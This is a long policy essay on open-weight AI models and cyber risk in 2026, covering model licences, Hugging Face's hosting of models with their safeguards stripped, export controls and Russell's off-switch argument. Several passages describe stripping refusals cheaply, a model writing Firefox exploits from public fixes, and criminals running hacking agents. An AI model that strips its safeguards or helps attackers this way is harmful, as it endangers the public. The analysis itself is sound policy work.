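On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited the earlier argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert still largely stood by it but was now nervous, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Lambert now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

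Black October is hard to interpret as evidence of harm. A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that somebody has reported, often so that others can fix it. A wave of disclosures could mean that defenders, attackers or both are finding more flaws. The disclosures also do not show which models people used. Lambert considers the Binance case a poor indicator because thieves have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for many years.

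Lambert and the testers reported no serious attack that had been publicly and convincingly traced to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The nearest case is an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents, and Axios reported the finding in August, before Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights. Open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so that description alone doesn't show that the model was open-weight.

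This absence is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The developer of a closed model may notice criminals misusing it and publish a report, but no developer sees what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and investigators may find only the damage. Researchers learned about the hacker who used Claude and Codex because he left his records on somebody else's server. Criminals could be using GLM-5.3 a lot without anyone being able to prove it, but damage on the scale some people feared in April would have been hard to miss.

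### The case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restricting AI models makes people less safe. His central claim in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) is that attackers and defenders can use the same model, so what matters is who adopts it faster and uses it better.

Saxe gives several reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage. They far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They control the software, so they can check it for flaws before releasing it. They may also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled, well-funded team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation with older methods. Saxe also infers that attackers are slow to change, because AI that could write convincing scam messages had been available for years without transforming crime.

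Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse, because Saxe thinks serious attackers avoid monitored services. The hackers in the Talos records mostly used closed models, which is evidence against this. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, businesses in democracies may come to rely on Chinese models to run commands on their servers, which Saxe considers a greater danger than the help American open-weight models would give attackers.

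The argument is strongest for large companies that write their own software and can fix it quickly. It is weaker for a small hospital that runs old programs and has no security staff. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, so more work by defenders overall does not protect the places where nobody does that work.

Saxe does not think open-weight models are harmless. Another of Saxe's posts, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents that do most of the work of a break-in and run on private computers where no one monitors them. Both posts came before GLM-5.3. The two positions are compatible if Saxe is right that nobody can stop these models from spreading. Stopping them would take cooperation between the United States and China, which Saxe thinks is out of reach, so the remaining choice is how well defenders prepare.

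### What a delay buys

People who agree that comparable open models will always arrive can still disagree about whether a few months matter. The best evidence that they do is Project Glasswing, whose members had found at least 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 existed. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. People had missed some of these flaws for decades, so it matters a great deal whether defenders or attackers are first to get a model that can find them.

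Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair. Suppose that defenders with early access find 60% of the flaws that attackers would later find with the open model. Suppose also that software makers repair 80% of these before the model arrives, and that 70% of users have installed the repairs by then. The share of the danger that the delay has removed is

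0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

These percentages are invented, but multiplying them shows why giving defenders a better model may not be enough. Even if defenders found every flaw, the share would rise only to 56%, because repairs would still reach users too slowly.

A security fix can even help attackers. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before users get the update. Anyone who reads that code can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer.

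An attacker would still have to get people to visit that page, as Lambert points out. But the experiment suggests that defenders need to do more than find flaws in the months before an open model arrives. They also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, because during that time a weaker model can use the fix to do what would otherwise take a stronger one.

Z.ai's two-week hold was useful mainly for testing the model and warning the makers of the most exposed software. Two weeks is too short for most organisations to find and repair many flaws or update much software. The gap between closed and open-weight models gives them longer. AISI's December results suggest that this gap has stayed roughly the same length as the models on both sides have improved, so defenders get a new head start with each new closed model, provided they are allowed to use it.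 Mythos 5 led open-weight models on AISI's new tests for about five months, but the US export order shut its users out for at least two weeks of that time.

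## Licence terms and hosting rules: Llama, Kimi K3 and Hugging Face

Moonshot and Z.ai can't recall the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but they published both models under licences. Unlike a government licence, a model's licence is a private agreement between the developer and users. In it, the developer can forbid certain uses, require anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same terms, and reserve the right to sue people who break them.

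A licence can forbid uses that no built-in safeguard could detect. A model that summarises documents can't detect whether its user is a newspaper or an army, but its developer can still forbid armies to use it. It is harder to find out that an army is using the model and make the army stop.

### What the licences require

Researchers and developers designed the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, to prevent misuse. Stable Diffusion came with one in 2022. It allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of other uses, including exploiting children, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same prohibitions. The developers also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but they had no way to do this on somebody's home computer. The licence did not require users to keep the filter switched on.

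Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires anyone who distributes the model or a version of it to include a copy of the agreement, and requires every user to follow a separate list of rules. If somebody breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and that person must then delete the model. Any lawsuit over the agreement must take place in California.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits terrorism, malware, weapons development, spam and much else, but it has no specific rule against removing the model's refusals. The later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so anyone who does this to Llama 4 breaks the terms even if nobody misuses the resulting model.

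The Kimi K3 licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, does not list forbidden uses. Users must obey the law but can otherwise modify the model as they like, which presumably includes removing its refusals. The other conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) explains that the previous model, Kimi K2, had only the display rule. The newsletter Interconnected pointed out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold.

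Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets people do almost anything as long as they keep the copyright notice. For GLM-5.3 it added one condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. A company that sells access to the model must pass Z.ai's security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion a year. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash still has the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

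| Licence | Forbidden uses | What people must pass on | Who needs further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL (Stable Diffusion) | A list | The same prohibitions | Nobody |
| Llama 4 | A long list, including removing safeguards | The whole agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release |
| Kimi K3 | Only illegal ones | The licence notice | Sellers of access with over $20 million a year |
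| GLM-5.3 | None listed | The licence notice | Sellers of access with over $10 billion a year |
| MIT (GLM-5.2) | None | The licence notice | Nobody |

The security review is the only condition in the Kimi and GLM licences that is clearly about safety. It could be useful because a large cloud company serves many customers, and Z.ai could insist that the company monitor them. But the review does nothing to stop a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware.

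Meta has since moved away from use restrictions. Saini (2026) reported in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that in August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, another standard licence with no list of forbidden uses. Brand and Lambert write that Google has also switched to Apache 2.0, while some leading Chinese developers are adding conditions. One of them, MiniMax, prohibits certain uses of its M3 model.

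### The military tool built on Llama

The best-known breach of a model's licence came to light in November 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

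Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But the reporters noted that Meta had few ways to enforce that policy because the models were public.

Under the licence, Meta could have ended the agreement, told the researchers to delete the model and sued them in California, but it could not have checked whether they had deleted every copy. Foreign state bodies can often claim immunity in American courts, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. Meta knew about ChatBIT only because the researchers had published a paper, which an army that wanted to keep such a tool secret would not have done.

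It is also unclear how much the researchers gained. They had trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pineau had an interest in playing down the incident, but the reporters couldn't confirm what the model could do, and the paper did not say whether anyone was using it.

A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta had always been able to waive its ban on military use, so the ban depended on which armies the company thought should have the model.

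Stricter enforcement would probably achieve little today. Chinese developers now make the leading open-weight models, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's licence as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis. A Chinese military researcher who lost access to Llama could download a better model from a Chinese company without breaking any terms.

### The search for a lawsuit

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley found that people regularly broke developers' terms, but that no developer had gone to court to enforce them. The only enforcement they found was some companies suspending users' accounts, which a developer can't do when people run the model themselves. No lawsuit over a forbidden use of downloaded weights appears to have followed.

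In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. Websites usually comply with such notices to protect themselves, so Meta did not have to prove in court that it owned a copyright. Copies kept circulating anyway.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's image models, and a court let the company seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft could accuse the group of breaking into a service, but that accusation would not apply to someone who downloads Llama and then misuses it.

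Commercial terms should be easier to enforce. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find the company. Willison counted seven providers offering the model through one marketplace on the day Moonshot published the weights. Such a company also has money and a reputation to lose. A fraudster who runs the same model at home is much harder to find and may not have enough money to be worth suing.

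### Whether anybody owns the weights

A copyright licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. If copyright protects a model's weights, people need the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer can attach conditions. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, anyone who obtains them may be free to copy them, and the licence is at most a contract with those who agreed to it.

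American copyright protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in *Feist v. Rural*, that hard work alone does not earn copyright, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a machine can't be the author. No person chooses the numbers in a model, called weights, because a training program adjusts them automatically. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright largely does not protect them.

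A developer could reply that people chose the data and the training method. Copyright also protects the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though a program called a compiler generates it from what the programmer wrote. However, unlike compiled software, weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. No American court appears to have settled the question.

Even with a copyright, a developer might struggle to enforce a ban on particular uses. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that a programmer could sue for copyright infringement when a company copied his free model-railway software without giving the required credit. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that people who used a bot to play World of Warcraft had broken their contract without infringing copyright, because playing with a bot doesn't violate any of the rights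 copyright gives an owner.

If courts applied the same reasoning to models, Meta would have a stronger claim against someone who distributed a modified Llama without the licence than against someone who obtained the model properly and then used it for a forbidden purpose. Meta could still sue the second person for breach of contract, but courts usually award compensation for the claimant's losses, and a company loses little money when someone misuses a model it gives away. Someone who got the file from a friend might also argue that they never agreed to the contract.

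### Hugging Face as a point of control

A hosting site can stop distributing a file from its own servers whether or not anybody owns a copyright in it. Hugging Face is the obvious place to try this because so many people get their models there.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. That is probably an undercount, since a wider search by 10a Labs had already found over 11,000 such models by early March, including repackaged copies. Neither figure shows how many people used the models or what they used them for.

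Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it as stripped of refusals for offensive hacking. Z.ai would have had little basis under its licence for demanding the removal, because the licence lets people modify the model and doesn't prohibit hacking.

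But the same maker's other stripped models stayed up. One was another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to the maker who stripped it, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found models from other makers that were openly advertised for offensive hacking, including one whose makers said they had tested its ability to write ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

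The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. A model that answers every question will help with hacking, but its maker may have wanted it for fiction or medical questions. The clearest evidence of purpose is often the model's name and description, which the maker can change in a minute. If Hugging Face acts only against models with incriminating names or descriptions, makers will mostly learn to write more innocuous ones.

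Hugging Face could instead remove every model whose refusals someone has deliberately stripped out. That rule would be easier to apply, since moderators could test whether a model still refuses harmful requests without guessing at anyone's motives, but it would also remove many models that people use harmlessly.

### Mass distribution and legitimate uses

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a collection of stripped models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering stripped models to everybody is different. He seems right about fraud and other crimes where the harm depends on how many people take part. A would-be fraudster who can't find a ready-made model may give up, or settle for one that still refuses some requests.

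Takedowns are less useful against a skilled group, which can download the original GLM-5.3 from the same site and remove its safeguards. The model's size makes this somewhat harder, since it has about 753 billion weights and needs expensive hardware. But noze found that within about a week of the release, other people had published several compressed versions, which need less memory.

People who make and use stripped models object that most of them mean no harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. His claim is hard to verify, and he is hardly neutral, but there are real examples of legitimate use. Tech Against Terrorism needed stripped models to measure how much difference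 refusals make, and Woodward agrees that such models help security professionals investigate flaws.

*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. The company used the ordinary version, so the case doesn't show that defenders need models with every refusal removed.

何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of stripped models don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andy Arditi, whose research made the usual method of removing refusals possible, feels torn. Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. A security firm, for example, could then have a model that helps with hacking but still refuses to help with biological weapons.

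A hosting site could also give stripped versions only to researchers who prove their identity and explain their work. That would preserve much of the research value while making casual misuse harder. It would work only for models that haven't already spread, and some people are preparing for takedowns. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive of mostly stripped models, whose users keep copies on their own computers in case the hosting sites delete the originals.

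## Government licences and export controls: from California's SB 1047 to the rules of 2026

A government can make rules that bind people who never accepted a model's licence, and can fine or jail those who break them. But its power mostly stops at the border, and many of the developers who matter most for this argument are now in China.

### Who would have answered for a modified model in California

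SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Probably no model released by then met both thresholds. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep such a model from helping someone cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have needed the ability to shut the model down.

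Open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off a file on someone else's computer, so Wiener narrowed the bill's shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. That made the duty possible to obey, but a company that had published its weights could have met it by turning off its own servers while copies elsewhere kept running.

The duty of care went further, because it also covered modified copies. Responsibility passed to the person who modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning it. Removing refusals costs far less. Lermen and colleagues did it to Llama 2 for $200, although that model was too small for the bill to cover. The company that published a model would therefore have remained responsible for what a copy without refusals could do.

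Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thought no open-source developer could comply with the bill. In *Politicians can't change math* (Howard, 2024), he argued that nobody can give an assurance that a released model is harmless, because anyone can change it, and changing less than 0.1% of its numbers can transform its behaviour. He compared the bill to making a microwave manufacturer promise, under penalty of perjury, that its ovens would be harmless even after customers had rebuilt them.

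Howard was criticising the June draft. In August, legislators removed the perjury penalty and made reasonable care the standard. His objection applies to a law that demands a guarantee, but a developer can still take reasonable care, for example by building and testing the most dangerous version of its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later. If that version is too dangerous and no safeguard will last, the only careful choice is to keep the weights private, so the bill might well have worked as a ban on open release for the most capable models.

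Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Toner's observation that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling supports his objection. With a fixed threshold, the number of dangerous models outside the bill's scope would have grown each year.

### The European rule on modified models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Its developer must then assess and reduce the serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines under which, as a rule of thumb, anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing.

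Training Llama 2 cost an estimated $3.44 million. If cost is proportional to computing, a third of that computing would cost about $1.15 million, or 5,700 times what Lermen and colleagues spent. The rule therefore applies to a company that largely retrains a model, but not to a person who removes its refusals.

Exempting developers who modify a model with little computing is sensible if the aim is to spare small firms that adapt a model to their own business. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a change matters for safety, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of Llama 2's refusal training with ten examples. Neither SB 1047 nor the European rule would give someone who removes a model's safeguards this way any duties as a developer. That person might still break a narrower criminal law, such as Britain's ban on image generators designed to depict child abuse.

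### Export controls on weights

Governments can also require a licence to export something. In January 2025, the Biden administration applied this to AI models in the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to any other country if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Another law firm, King & Spalding, noted that open-weight models were exempt.

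*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. The exemption makes some sense because export licensing depends on vetting recipients, which is impossible when anyone can download the file. But it also allowed a company to avoid the rule by irreversibly publishing its weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescinding regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the government never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission also removed the export category for model weights.

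The government can still impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. It sent one to Anthropic in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law supported the letter. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Claude a question receives only the answer, not the model's weights, and the government had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

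Officials could reply that foreigners can copy a model by distilling its answers. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Handing over a model's weights, however, probably does count as a release of technology.

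If this is right, the legal basis for export controls is strongest when a company is about to give someone unpublished weights. It is weaker for people who only use the model, and the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. Unpublished weights are an obvious candidate, since a licence can still determine who gets them. Companies that run models for other people are another, since they can check their customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail and recognise that these companies are often well placed to deal with misuse.

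A person who already has the file needs neither the developer nor a hosting company. An article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Export controls would not cover an American who removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack an American hospital, because nothing is exported.

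### Licensing in all but name

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a statement that an opinion piece in American Courant quotes and disputes. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls the framework voluntary in name only.

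The case for calling this licensing rests mostly on what happened in June. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the action against Anthropic might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. A company that turned down the voluntary review would have to wonder whether it would face similar action.

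The order itself still differs from a licence because it does not require a company to wait for approval. Under a formal licensing system, a company would also know what it had to do to get a licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Developers therefore seem to have much of the burden of a licensing system without the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with one.

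The review also leaves out open-weight models, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Its author opposes banning these models but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. The argument that users can remove safeguards supports reviewing open-weight models in particular, because the weeks before release are the last chance to fix them.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export freely. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

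The fullest explanation of the draft is *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The account was trying to calm fears that China was closing its AI industry to the world, so it had reason to stress what the draft does not restrict. It says the draft concentrates on data security, sensitive uses and computing hardware. For example, companies could not export a model trained on what China classes as core national data. The criteria include more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, and ability ranked in the world's top ten.

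Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, so a company could export almost as soon as it had reported its plans. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the model itself or installs it on servers abroad.

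DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, have already registered under interim rules and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

Kimi K3, with nearly three trillion weights, is over the size limit, but it is already public, so the draft would change nothing for people who have it. Moonshot could expect an automatic licence for an open-source successor unless the new model fell into a prohibited category. Still, the government would learn from registration which powerful models were about to come out. If officials later decided to test them for dangerous abilities, with the safeguards removed, they would have a procedure for doing so.

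### A ban on building

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, which usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. In November the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

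A ban on building avoids the problem of people removing a model's safeguards, because the model is never built. It also directly prohibits building a version without them, at least for Americans. But it could not recall the open-weight models that people already have.

### The case for regulating uses

Howard thinks that all laws of this kind aim at the wrong thing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he claims, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse. On this view, the only way to prevent misuse is to withhold the model from everyone and offer the public a restricted service instead.

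The few people with full access to the model would have far more power than everyone else, so others would try hard to get access too. A rich company or a government could train its own model for around $100 million, by Howard's 2023 estimate, and others could use bribery, blackmail or theft. Howard therefore expects controls to keep out ordinary people but not the people we should worry about most. He also warns that a board with the power to license the best models might become the most powerful group in the world.

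Events in 2026 partly support Howard. In June the American government decided within days who could use two companies' most capable models, using criteria that outsiders could not examine. His prediction that limits on computing would be unenforceable, because people could pool their home computers to train large models, has held up less well. Companies with large data centres still make the leading models.

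Howard's alternative is to punish people who use AI to do harm, and to regulate risky applications, such as those in medicine. He would also secure dangerous facilities and equipment, such as chemical laboratories and DNA printers, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. In 2024 he added that the law could hold developers responsible for how other people use a model, as long as nobody has changed it. Under that rule, developers would not be responsible for how other people use a model whose safeguards have been removed.

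### When punishment comes too late

*Frontier AI Regulation* holds that governments need to require testing before a model's release because its abilities can be unpredictable. Howard quotes the paper and replies that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. That is true, but it does not follow that the law should wait until someone uses the model. As Özcan and colleagues stress, developers cannot recall weights after release, so the last chance to prevent a dangerous use may come long before the use.

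Punishment deters crime when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Suppose a fraud earns $10,000 and the police catch one fraudster in ten. A penalty worth more than $100,000 should then deter most people who weigh the risk. If some commit fraud anyway, each does limited damage, and the courts can make some of them repay their victims. But someone who releases an engineered virus may expect to die in the outbreak, and no court can compensate millions of people.

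Howard's proposals for laboratories and DNA printers partly answer this objection, because they would block an attack before it happened without restricting any model. He argues that securing this equipment would be a much smaller and less invasive task than controlling the world's computers. The disagreement over biology is then mostly about whether governments will finish securing it before capable open-weight models arrive, and whether every country with a suitable laboratory will do so. There are fewer places to put a similar barrier against hacking.

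Some people propose requiring safety tests for powerful models, open or closed, instead of banning any group of them. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) favours this, as does Anthropic in the position it published in July. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting the same abilities.

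In the United States, a law that required permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Judge Patel's 1996 ruling that encryption code is speech came in a lawsuit over a similar requirement, the export licence for encryption software. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

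### The case against banning open models

A week after the order against Anthropic, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the government might restrict open models next, perhaps unintentionally. They argue that students learn from open software, that inventors can build on it without paying or fearing a lawsuit, and that it keeps large companies from becoming monopolies. They see open-weight AI models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI.

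Lambert and Xu also think that openness makes AI safer, because more people can find and fix faults. This is convincing for the software that runs a model, where a repair removes the fault for everyone who installs it, but much less so for refusals. However many people notice that a model's refusals are easy to remove, the person who removed them will not install the repair. Lambert and Xu accept that open models near the frontier are worth watching for security problems.

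Their strongest argument is that if the United States limited its open-weight models, other countries would adopt China's. Many American start-ups already build on Chinese open-weight models because these cost less, and much of the world wants open models, whoever makes them. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, similarly expects that shutting down American open-weight work would spread Chinese models without slowing China. Such a ban would do little to prevent misuse unless it also made the foreign models unavailable.

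### Which laws reach a developer abroad

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Hold on a developer in another country |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Penalties for companies that do business in California |
| EU AI Act | In force | Fines, or removal from the European market |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced | Little, because it exempted open-weight models |
| US review before release | Operating under unpublished rules | Little, for the same reason |
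| China's draft list | Draft, with registration under way | Binds developers in China, not elsewhere |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress | Little without other countries' agreement |

The European law formally has the widest reach, but its effect depends on what a company stands to lose. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading the weights to a public site as an offer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese developers as giving the weights away so that they can sell related services. A developer with that plan has European customers to protect, but one that only wants its model to spread can ignore a fine. People can also keep sharing copies after the official download page has closed.

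American officials have considered more direct pressure. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would almost certainly put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Being listed can hurt a company badly, particularly if it depends on American chips, but it doesn't stop the company from giving its models away. Sharma also discusses proposals to make American firms liable for hosting Chinese models. These would affect cloud companies and ordinary customers far more than a criminal with a private copy.

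An agreement between governments would close some of these gaps, but existing agreements offer little basis for one. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, whether and how far existing multilateral export standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation. For now, China's government has the most control over Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and its draft would let them publish new models almost automatically.

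## Aligned AI and chips that run only approved software: Stuart Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is best known for his work on keeping control of AI that becomes more capable than people. He says that even a complete solution to that problem would not stop somebody from building an AI without using it. He wants chips that run software only if it comes with evidence that it is safe. Such chips could restrain even developers whom a government has no power to fine, because nearly everyone who trains a large model depends on the same few chip-makers.

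### What a safe design leaves open

Researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably pursues what people want. Russell proposed a way to build one in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and summarises the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do.

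The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the owner can tell a bad plan from a good one and stop it, the possible loss disappears and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by letting anyone switch it off.

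But whoever builds the robot can leave the uncertainty out and give it a fixed goal, as Russell says designers do with almost all AI now. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, imagines a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world, removes "the safety catch" and deploys a badly designed system that destroys the world instead. He expects honest companies to support safety standards, because one company's failure would hurt the whole industry. He is less hopeful about enforcing the standards on everyone else, and compares the task to fighting malware, which has gone badly. In lecture slides from 2020, Russell called the problem of misuse "completely unsolved".

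Even with its safeguard in place, an AI that satisfies its user's preferences might satisfy a criminal's. Russell lists the preferences of evil people as an open research problem.

Progress on alignment could even make misuse more likely. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) warns that some alignment work may give people a false sense of security about accidents and misuse, and lead them to skip precautions.

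### The second system problem

The blogger dynomight's *The second system problem* gives the rebuilding form of the argument, but with a second builder who is careless rather than malicious. In its scenario, one person solves the very hard problem of building a harmless AI. Somebody else sees how useful it is and builds another, but gets the safety part wrong, and everyone dies.

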